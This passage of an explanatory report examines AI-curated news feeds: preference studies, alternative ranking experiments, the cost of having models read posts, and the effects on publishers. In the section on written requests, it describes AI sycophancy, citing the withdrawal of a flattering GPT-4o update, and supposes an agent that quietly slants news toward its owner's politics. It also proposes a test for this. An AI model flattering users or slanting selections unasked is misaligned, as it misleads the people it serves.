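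Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found less evidence that people would choose a one-sided feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, they gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Some people reacted to posts from low-quality sources but gave that kind of post one coin or none. The researchers interviewed 20 of them and asked each to build a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative.

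The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same 15 posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. Their measure of overlap gave the most weight to the top of each list. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so on average participants moved popular posts down or left them out, rather than just ignoring popularity. They favoured reliable sources, and their feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did.

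Twenty people are too few to represent young adults, and Kim and colleagues excluded four who showed no gap between their reactions and their coins. The engagement feed was also cruder than a real one, because it used everyone's reactions and didn't adapt to the imaginary person.

The biggest limitation is that participants were choosing for someone else. It's easy to recommend fact-checks and opposing views to a stranger. The Twitter users were judging posts for their own feeds, which may be why they favoured their own side.

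Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which outlets to trust.

### Does a written request to an AI solve the problem?

Letting readers request what they want in writing avoids some of these difficulties. Someone who asks for local politics doesn't have to see stories about celebrity divorces because of one careless click. A language model may also recognise a reliable outlet when the reader can't, although the model is also biased towards some outlets.

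People can use explicit controls to change their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users chose how much weight to give different values. The resulting feeds reflected those choices and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

If a reader asks only for conservative columnists, a model that leaves out the liberal ones is doing what was asked. It's more troubling if the reader asks for "the most important news about immigration" and the model uses what it learned about the reader's politics in earlier conversations to pick articles the reader will agree with. The reader didn't ask for a slant and may not notice it.

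AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a feed on clicks is much the same mistake, since a click, like a quick rating, can reflect what pleases someone at that moment. But OpenAI's problem arose in conversation, so we can't infer from it how much models flatter people when choosing news.

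To test whether an agent chooses articles that flatter its owner, an experimenter could give two copies of the agent the same articles and the same neutral request, but tell one that its owner is a Democrat and the other that its owner is a Republican. Any consistent difference in their choices would come from what they had been told about their owners. The Bonsai trial can't answer this question, because it measured whether posts matched people's requests, and a flattering selection could match them perfectly.

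Some researchers who build feeds around users' stated values share this worry. Epstein's team made a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the values users say they hold. He warned that it might do little more than echo personal tastes, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). His colleague Michael Bernstein said feeds should not "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with".

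Written requests also go out of date. A young adult in Kim's study said that people might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else". An agent could ask its owner for new instructions every week, but many people would find that tiresome. It could also update the request by tracking which stories its owner opens, but then it would be learning from clicks again.

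## Can a different ranking goal reduce the distortions?

A platform can keep its candidate pool and models but rank posts by a score other than predicted engagement, such as one that favours posts both political sides like. In 2024, researchers tested several such scores on real users without needing the platforms' cooperation. The new rankings could greatly change what people saw, but they only slightly changed how people felt about the other political side.

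### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. A simple version scores each post by the lower of the two sides' ratings. The table shows three invented posts with ratings from Democrats and Republicans on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republican senators | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
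| Guide to a new tax rule | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Video of a Democratic rally | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The rally video ranks first by total, and the attack and the tax guide tie. Ranking by the lower rating instead puts the tax guide first and the attack last.

This rule scores a post only by the lower of the two sides' ratings, so a post rated 5 and 3 scores no higher than one rated 3 and 3. It can also rank an accurate report low because one side would rather not read it.

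Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, note that the same basic idea is behind Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts. Meta has also used it as a signal for ranking comments. In their version, GPT-4o mini predicted how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified only if both predicted ratings were at least 3 out of 5. The researchers didn't systematically check these predictions against real people's ratings, so any bias in the model's predictions about either party may have affected the ranking.

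### Scoring tone, adding news and letting users decide

A ranking can also score the text itself and leave out who would approve of it. Stray and colleagues used Perspective API, a set of models from Google's Jigsaw unit that rate text for qualities such as compassion or insult. One of their rankings averaged six constructive qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Another also subtracted hostile ones:

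score = constructive − ½ × divisive − ½ × toxic

The divisive part covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and "us versus them" language. The toxic part covers rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose an angry patient's account of a hospital's failures scores 0.5 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive ones and 0.2 for toxic ones. A polite question about bus timetables scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The patient's account ranks higher on constructive qualities alone, but the subtraction cuts its score to 0.1, below the bus question's 0.3. A rule like this can push down justified anger as well as unjustified anger.

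These classifiers don't always measure what they are named for. Stray and colleagues dropped a "nuance" classifier because it had mostly learned to detect long comments.

Another approach is to add posts. The same team chose 95 news outlets listed as highly reliable by both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, another company that rates news sources. Their software drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It then inserted the posts closest in subject to those already in a user's feed, up to 15% of the posts the user saw each day.

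Users can also set the goal themselves, as in the two experiments on value-based ranking described earlier. A model scores how strongly each post expresses various values, and the software multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and adds the results. If a user gives tolerance a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1, a post that scores 0.6 for tolerance and 0.2 for dominance gets a total of 1.0. A post that scores 0.1 for tolerance and 0.9 for dominance gets −0.7, so it ranks lower.

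Users can also pick a ready-made ranking. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe one they built for Bluesky that collects posts about scientific work from each user's network. More than 1,000 people use it every day.

### Moving hostile posts down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. They ran the study in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X, and *Science* published it in 2025.

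A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. About a third of political posts were hostile by this measure, and they made up roughly a tenth of the whole feed.

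In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. The study lasted ten days. The extension only recorded normal behaviour for the first three days, then changed the feeds for the remaining seven.

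Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows differences from the control group.

| | Moving hostile posts down | Adding hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

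The opposite results are strong evidence that the posts caused the change, although each confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The effect doesn't seem to depend simply on the number of posts, since removing 90% of hostile posts changed feelings no more than adding about a quarter.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But by the final survey, a day after the experiment, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable, and there was no later survey to show how long the extra warmth lasted.

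Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts when hostile posts were ranked lower, but that isn't strong evidence that X would lose nothing. Users with the changed ranking liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The gap could be chance, but if it's real, X would lose about one like in six.

### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

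A few very active accounts write much of the toxic political content on social media, so a ranking could also limit how often they appear. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested this with 2,000 Bluesky users over eight weeks around the November 2024 election. They randomly gave each person one of three feeds:

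- a chronological feed;
- a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which also started from predicted engagement but adjusted the order of political posts.

The diversified feed ranked likely toxic political posts lower and constructive ones higher. It also ranked political posts lower if they came from anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, a limit that only about 1% of users exceed.

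These adjustments can be small. In a pilot version, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was purely toxic and by 1.02 if it was purely constructive. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes would rank equally with a purely constructive one with about 690.

The engagement feed showed more political content and moral outrage than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports increases of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage.

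People with the engagement feed also thought their network disliked the other party more. According to Kellogg Insight, they underestimated how accepting others were of toxic posts, perhaps because they had seen so many users arguing with the people who posted them. The researchers had expected a different error. A quotation in Northwestern University's release describes the opposite, that people overestimated how accepting others were.

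The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. William Brady, who led the study, argued that calmer feeds don't necessarily drive people away. The experiment couldn't really test that, because it required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

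The ranking's formula directly penalises toxic political posts, so its designers built in part of the fall in toxicity, even though Brady also said that the ranking made no "top-down decision about content itself".

The team first called this feed "representative". One referee wrote in the study's peer-review file that the feed seemed designed to depolarize. The researchers answered that a feed can represent either a platform's posts or its people. If one person posts 50 times a day and ten others post once each, that person writes 50 of the 60 posts but is one of 11 people. The diversified feed was meant to represent people, while the chronological feed came closest to the actual mix of posts on Bluesky.

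Referees also doubted that the planned experiment was large enough to detect changes in people's own dislike of the other party, since earlier studies had found very small effects. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people see and what they believe about others than about their own attitudes. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a more mixed platform.

### Five rankings on three platforms

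Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Four were the rankings described above: by approval from both parties, by constructive tone, by constructive minus hostile tone, and with added news. The fifth replaced the most political 20% of a user's feed, mostly with posts that challenged stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.

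The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the usual feeds. The first two columns are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes a day.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Good experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive minus hostile tone | −0.042\* | −0.016 | −0.37\* | +0.48\* | −0.22\* |
| Constructive tone | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
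| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | −0.46\* | +0.36\* | −0.14 |
| Approval from both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51\* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | −0.38\* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| **All five combined** | **−0.027\*** | **−0.038\*** | **−0.37\*** | **+0.32\*** | **−0.20\*** |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The combined fall in affective polarization is tiny. On average, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-degree scale, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees (95% confidence interval for the change roughly −3.0 to +0.1), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The combined result is significant only on a broader index that also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

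Stray and colleagues call the 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 in the earlier X experiment, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other, which narrows if they warm towards the other party or cool towards their own. Both changes seem to have contributed about equally. If so, feelings towards the other party warmed by less than one degree.

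Chance is another possible explanation. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes. With ten unrelated outcomes tested at the 5% level and no real effects, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. All five rankings pointed towards less polarization, which is reassuring, but this is weaker support than five separate experiments would give because the rankings shared one control group.

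Most other outcomes didn't measurably change, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose slightly.

Users also reported fewer good experiences when asked about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content. The decline came mainly from adding news and posts that challenge stereotypes. These posts came from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and many people find news depressing or dislike having their assumptions challenged.

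Most of the alternative rankings reduced time spent on Facebook, as expected, since platforms try to increase engagement. More surprisingly, time on X rose by about a tenth, from a low base of three minutes a day. X's own ranking may therefore promote hostile posts without being the best way to keep people there.

The combined times need some caution. They are almost identical to those Stray and colleagues report for the two tone-based rankings alone, so the other three rankings seem to have had little influence. A simple average across all five gives smaller changes: +0.13 minutes on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit.

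The ranking by approval from both parties, which follows the idea of bridging most closely, did worst on X, where it cut the time people spent by about a sixth and had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The differences between rankings could be due to chance, and a language model predicted what each party would approve of, so this result doesn't show that bridging fails. But the evidence is better for ranking hostile posts lower or adding news.

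### Who stayed to the end

The team screened more than 250,000 people. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison between rankings. But those who remained may be unusually patient or motivated by the $5 they received for each follow-up survey.

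People also had the new rankings for less than six months before that survey. The tone-based rankings started in September and the other three in October (21 October on Facebook), so some participants had them for only about three months.

### Would the effects grow if everyone had the new ranking?

Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could achieve more than their extension did, because the extension worked only in a desktop browser and most people use social media mainly on their phones. If half of a participant's scrolling was on a phone, the extension re-ranked only the other half. If the effect grew in proportion, re-ranking all of it would narrow the 40-degree gap by three degrees instead of 1.5.

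They also expect people's behaviour to change. Someone who feels less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would make friends' feeds calmer too. Politicians and journalists might stop writing to provoke outrage if it no longer brought them readers. Like the earlier feed experiments, this one changed too few people's feeds to reveal such effects.

The argument is plausible, but authors could also adapt in less welcome ways. If a ranking rewarded compassion and personal stories, campaign staff could add touching anecdotes to the same attacks. Spammers manipulated Digg's votes in much the same way. An experiment in which authors have no reason to game the score can't show how well it would work when they have one.

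How long an effect lasts and how many people it reaches matter as well as its size. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarization, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were single sessions, though, and according to the review, their effects may not last or reach many people. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

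### Is ranking the main cause?

A better ranking can do only so much if the distortions have other causes. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a minimal platform where language-model agents with different personas could post, repost and follow each other. Three familiar problems appeared: the agents formed echo chambers, a small elite got most of the attention, and political extremists had outsized influence.

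The researchers then tried six remedies, including bridging-based ranking and hiding the number of likes and reposts. These brought only modest improvements, and some made matters worse. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the problems to reposting, which affects whom people follow, and that network then determines what they see. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X offers some support, since the accounts people had followed under the ranked feed still shaped their chronological feeds.

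*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on real users and also concludes that people blame algorithms too much. It disputes the claims that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content and that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

Even if these problems can arise without elaborate ranking, ranking may still add to them. On Bluesky, people with the engagement feed saw far more outrage than people with the chronological feed, although both groups used the same platform during the same weeks. The simulation's agents are also language models, probably trained on thousands of articles about angry, divided social networks, and they may be reproducing the behavior those articles describe.

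Another simulation found that ranking matters a lot, at least for news. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gave 13,835 agents real posts from X and tested three ways of promoting verified news: adding more of it, moving it up the feed and attaching celebrity names to it. All three increased the agents' engagement with news, and moving it up the feed had the largest effect. The results for adding news broadly matched those of a comparable study with people.

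This doesn't refute Larooij and Törnberg, because it measured engagement with news, while they measured the shape of a whole network. Engagement is also a poor guide to how much people learn. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants who received extra news did no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones.

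## What does an AI-curated feed cost, and who pays?

A platform that uses a language model to choose posts pays for all the text the model reads. This costs very little if the model reads each post once and the platform shares the results among all users. Having the model read posts again for every user costs thousands of times more, which largely explains why the biggest platforms don't do it.

### The price of reading

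AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens for text sent to GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its main models. Google Cloud listed the same price for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and $0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The estimate below uses the $0.10 price and assumes that:

- users write 100 million posts a day, the number Musk said Grok would read;
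- each post takes 100 tokens, or about 75 words;
- the platform has 500 million daily users;
- each user's candidate pool contains 1,500 posts;
- the model's instructions and answers cost nothing.

| What the model reads | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every new post, once | 10 billion | $1,000 |
| 50 finalists for each user, once a day | 2.5 trillion | $250,000 |
| 1,500 candidates for each user, once a day | 75 trillion | $7.5 million |
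| 1,500 candidates at each of 5 billion refreshes | 750 trillion | $75 million |

Reading 1,500 candidates once a day costs 1.5 cents per user, or $5.48 a year. Twitter's revenue in 2021, its last full year as a public company, was about $23 per daily user, so the daily reading would have used almost a quarter of that revenue. At ten refreshes a day, it would have cost more than double the revenue.

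Some of the assumptions keep the estimate low. If the model scores posts one at a time, the platform has to send its instructions with each post. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would make the bill 21 times as high at full price, or about three times as high at the $0.01 rate OpenAI charges for reusing text it has recently processed. Pictures and videos also cost more than text. By Google's count for its older models, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,290 tokens, and a minute of silent video takes about 15,500, as many as 155 text posts.

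Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Google halves its prices for work that can wait, and a platform that runs its own model doesn't pay another company's profit margin.

Prices also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20. The later GPT-6 Luna costs half as much. But a price cut lowers every row of the table by the same proportion, so reading 1,500 posts for each user would still cost 7,500 times as much as reading every post once. A platform might also want a better model, and GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna.

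### Why platforms share the reading

These costs favour the design X uses, in which Grok labels each post once for all users and a separate model, which doesn't read the text, ranks the posts for each user. If Grok wrote a 20-token label for each of the 100 million posts, the labels would add only $1,000 a day at GPT-6 Luna's output price. But one wrong label affects every user's feed.

A language model could also rank just the 50 posts that a cheaper model scored highest. This would cost about 18 cents per user a year, which a large platform could probably afford, but the language model couldn't restore a good post that the cheaper one had dropped.

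Written requests cost even less to process. Reading one 50-token request from each of the 500 million users would cost $2,500. Google and Meta therefore have a financial reason to turn requests into signals for their existing rankers, besides any wish to protect their advertising income.

A small site can afford more thorough reading because all its readers share the result. Meenan puts the cost of running news-tldr, excluding his own time, at $0.20 a day in the worst case, or $73 a year, although he admits he can't make sense of Google's billing reports. A cloud credit included with his Google subscription covers it. He keeps the cost down by using Google's half-price tier and leaving most of the reading to the cheaper of his two models.

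Web searches add to the cost of running an agent. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so one search costs as much as having Luna read 1,000 posts.

### Compared with an editor

Suppose an editor costs $100,000 a year in salary and overheads. The table compares the yearly cost per reader of employing her, running a site like Meenan's, and having a model read 1,500 posts a day for each reader.

| | 1,000 readers | 1 million readers |
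|---|---|---|
| One editor, one shared page | $100 | 10 cents |
| A model, one shared page | 7 cents | Less than 0.01 cents |
| A model reading separately for each reader | $5.48 | $5.48 |

Above about 18,000 readers, the editor costs less than having a model read separately for each person. Thirty such editors working for Apple News's reported 85 million monthly users would cost about 3.5 cents per user a year. A publisher can save most of an editor's salary by having a model choose one front page for everybody, but may spend more than her salary if the model makes a personal selection for each of a million people.

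### What each way of paying rewards

A company that funds its feed with advertising earns more when people stay on the app longer, because they see more ads. Most of the redesigned rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced time on Facebook, which would probably cost Meta money even if users were better off. Advertising also lets people use a feed without paying, including those who could not afford to.

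A subscription rewards a company for keeping customers, however little they read, so Noscroll's most profitable customers may be those who rarely open a digest and forget to cancel. Trend Hunter reports that Noscroll costs $9.99 a month, after a free sample digest and a seven-day trial. That is about $120 a year, far more than the $5.48 for reading 1,500 posts a day, but the fee also has to cover searches, summaries, text messages and staff. Because the fee is flat, every extra article the agent reads lowers the profit, which gives Noscroll a reason to read less or use a cheaper model.

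Few people may be willing to pay. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found in 2025 that 18% of people in 20 mostly rich countries had paid for online news in the past year.

Venture investors can pay a company's costs for a few years, hoping it will grow enough to repay them many times over. Particle, the app that combines several outlets' coverage into one summary, raised $10.9 million in 2024 in a round led by the investment firm Lightspeed. The money lets Particle offer a good service below cost, but users can't tell what the company will have to do later to make money.

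Artifact had the same problem, although its founders paid for it themselves instead of raising money from investors. Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, who also founded Instagram, launched the personalised news app in 2023. They announced its closure in January 2024, saying that a core group of users loved it but the market opportunity wasn't big enough. Yahoo bought the technology that April.

Public money would free a feed from depending on advertisers or subscribers, but a public broadcaster would have to persuade politicians that its feed was worth funding. That gives it a reason to reach a wide audience, but can also discourage coverage that upsets the government. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already set aside for public broadcasting.

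Companies can also sell ad space in an AI's answers or digests. The AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, promising that the ads would not influence its answers. Paid items would matter more in a digest than in a long feed, because one sponsored story takes up a fifth of a five-story digest. Even if that story were labeled as sponsored, readers would not know which story it had replaced.

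### What summaries do to publishers

Every digest depends on reporting that someone else paid for. Links can help publishers recover that cost. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found that visits to Spanish news sites fell after Google News closed in Spain in 2014 because of a law that required it to pay publishers. A summary, by contrast, can satisfy readers who would otherwise have opened the article.

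The best evidence comes from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested them in a field experiment, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. PPC Land reported that in the latest version, with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an Overview appeared, while clicks on sponsored results did not change. Users were no more satisfied with their searches. Google could therefore keep its advertising clicks while publishers lost visitors.

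Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a decline as in the year before, according to data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). If both years' figures cover the same publishers, more than half of these visits disappeared in two years. In a Reuters Institute survey published in January 2026, 280 media leaders expected a fall of 43% over three years (University of Oxford, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*).

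The experiment does not necessarily explain Chartbeat's figure, although both are about 40%. It measured only searches with an Overview, and Overviews appear on about a fifth of results pages, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. If clicks were spread evenly across searches, a 40% loss on a fifth of them would reduce the total by only 8%. Overviews also existed before July 2025, so they could add to the decline after that date only by appearing on more searches or reducing clicks more on each one.

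People also search less after they start using chatbots. The same article describes a study of 2,041 Americans who started using them in 2023. Their searches did not change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Visits to the 500 biggest sites held steady, but traffic to the smallest sites, which together made up a quarter of the total, fell by 41.8%. The researchers did not assign people to use chatbots, so other changes in these users' habits may have contributed.

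The total loss of readers is harder to measure than the loss of Google visits. Visits to the 50 largest American news sites fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026 (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*). But July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, when Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman shot Donald Trump. Search Engine Land reports that weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, because more readers came directly or through private messages. The French newspaper Le Monde says its audience hasn't fallen since AI Overviews arrived in France (Southern (2026), in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*).

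Well-known newspapers can attract readers without Google more easily than a small local site can. Chatbots won't make up for lost Google traffic, since they supplied 0.4% of visits to the 50 American sites. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to sources, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media (PPC Land). The chatbot figure is probably a better guide to digests than the Google experiment, though digest readers may behave differently because they have asked for news.

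### Paying for the articles

AI companies pay some publishers for their articles. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI. In 2025 the Journal put Amazon's payments to The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the Times's revenue. About 400 publishers have joined Google's pilot for licensing news to its AI, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The biggest outlets have the most power to negotiate, and a company that pays for their articles has a reason to use them more.

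Publishers have had less success in forcing Google to pay. An American judge, Amit Mehta, dismissed antitrust claims that the publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg had brought over Google's AI Overviews. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to give publishers control over the use of their search content in its generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The competition lawyer Tim Cowen objected that the order "doesn't provide a mechanism for monetisation" (Stronach, *Study*). A publisher that opts out alone may also gain nothing, because Google can summarise a rival's article about the same event.

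Revenue sharing pays publishers according to how much their articles are used. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. If a subscriber's AI agent used ten articles a day, publishers would get about 1.3 cents for each. Governments can try to make platforms pay for news, but Meta responded to such a law in Canada by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in 2023.

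Publishers can also charge AI companies for crawling, or fetching pages automatically. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system for this in July 2025. The right price depends on how many people will use the fetched article. Suppose each fetch costs one cent. A shared site that fetches 1,000 articles a day pays $10 a day however many readers it has, so publishers could lose far more in visits than they earn. A personal agent that fetches 100 articles a day pays $365 a year for a single reader, three times the price of Noscroll. Crawling charges would therefore push AI news services towards shared digests, much as the cost of reading does.

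### Can an agent get the posts?

A user's agent can choose only from posts it can reach. Noscroll, for example, depends on users connecting their X accounts, according to Villpress' *Noscroll Wants to End Doomscrolling by Hiring an AI Bot*. If X withdrew that access, Noscroll would lose much of its information about its customers.

Platforms have cut off outside software before. In January 2023 Twitter banned alternative apps for reading tweets, such as Tweetbot. It then ended free use of its API, the channel through which other programs request data. A basic plan later that year cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, or one cent each. Having a model read a post costs a thousandth of a cent at the price used above, so access cost 1,000 times as much. Reddit also began charging for API access in 2023, and the popular reading app Apollo closed because its developer expected to owe about $20 million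 a year.

Platforms have some good reasons to restrict access. An agent's owner doesn't see the ads, and a program that collects one user's feed also collects other people's posts. A fee could replace the lost ad revenue. Twitter's 2021 revenue of $23 per daily user comes to about $2 a month, which would fit within Noscroll's price. But the people most likely to buy an agent are probably heavy users, who are worth more than average to advertisers.

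Open networks avoid these charges. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds from its posts, which is why many of the experiments with written requests were run there. Moving posts between open networks can also be cheap. Bridgy, a non-profit service that connects them, has cut its monthly costs from 15 cents per active user to about three cents, according to *Notable links* (2026).

### Will agents replace platform feeds?

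Some people predict that language models will displace the platforms' feeds. They argue that platforms funded by advertising have little reason to obey a request such as "no more videos about Trump", so a new company will offer this first. It would probably start with blogs and news, because text is cheap for a model to process and often open to anyone, and the platforms would copy it once they began losing users.

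The main objection is that the most popular posts and videos are on platforms that don't let outsiders rank them. An agent that Instagram has blocked can't show someone a friend's Instagram pictures. Many people also don't want to describe their interests, as some participants in the Bonsai trial found when they tried. A feed that learns from behaviour can find things they would never have thought to ask for.

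So far, the platforms have reacted before losing many users. Between August and October 2026, Google, YouTube and Meta all announced ways to make written requests. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54% of people used social media and video networks for news, compared with 10% for AI chatbots (The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026)). Even with fast growth, chatbots would need years to catch up.

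An agent is a more immediate threat to news sites and blogs than to Instagram or TikTok, because it can read and summarise their articles without a platform's permission. If those sites respond by blocking crawlers or putting more articles behind paywalls, the agent will have fewer good sources to choose from.

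## Can a feed be unbiased, and who would decide?

Whoever runs a feed, whether a platform, a publisher or a reader's own agent, has to give some stories places that others could have had. People who call the result biased are comparing it with a baseline, and they tend to have one of these in mind:

- **The candidate pool.** The feed should have the same mix as everything it could have shown. Publishers can then gain space just by publishing more.
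- **Chronological order.** This appeals to people who don't trust anyone to pick.
- **Equal space for each side.** Someone has to decide how many sides there are and which of them count.
- **The public's views.** Each side gets space in proportion to its support, which makes it hard for an unpopular idea to become a popular one.
- **Expert judgement of accuracy and importance.** Experts can often agree on accuracy. They agree much less on importance, as Hagar and colleagues found.
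- **The reader's considered wishes.** These differ from one reader to the next, so no single feed can satisfy them.

Platforms often defend another baseline, predicted engagement, as giving people what they want.

### Ten places to fill

Suppose a country has two parties, Red and Blue, with equal public support. A feed has ten places to fill from one day's pool of 100 political stories, of which 60 favour Red and 40 favour Blue. The stories favouring Blue are angrier, and they make up seven of the ten with the highest predicted engagement.

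| Baseline | Red stories | Blue stories |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the pool | 6 | 4 |
| Equal space, or the public's views | 5 | 5 |
| Highest predicted engagement | 3 | 7 |

No selection can meet all three baselines. A feed with five stories from each party favours Blue by one story compared with the pool, and favours Red by two compared with engagement. Averaging the baselines doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide how much each one counts. Equal weights give 4.7 Red stories, while counting the pool twice gives 5.

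Now suppose the feed's owner adds a filter that removes stories with false claims, whoever published them. It removes three Red stories and 12 Blue ones, leaving 57 and 28. A feed matching that mix would have seven Red stories and three Blue, so Blue would lose one of its four places even though the filter's designer had no political aim.

The owner could go back to giving each party five places without readmitting any false stories. That would treat the parties equally, but an accurate Blue story would have about an 18% chance of a place, compared with about 9% for an accurate Red one.

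The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in AI, he argued that no institution could achieve all three and considered neutrality of effect impossible. The filter in this example is neutral in aim but not in effect.

### When an accuracy filter hits one side harder

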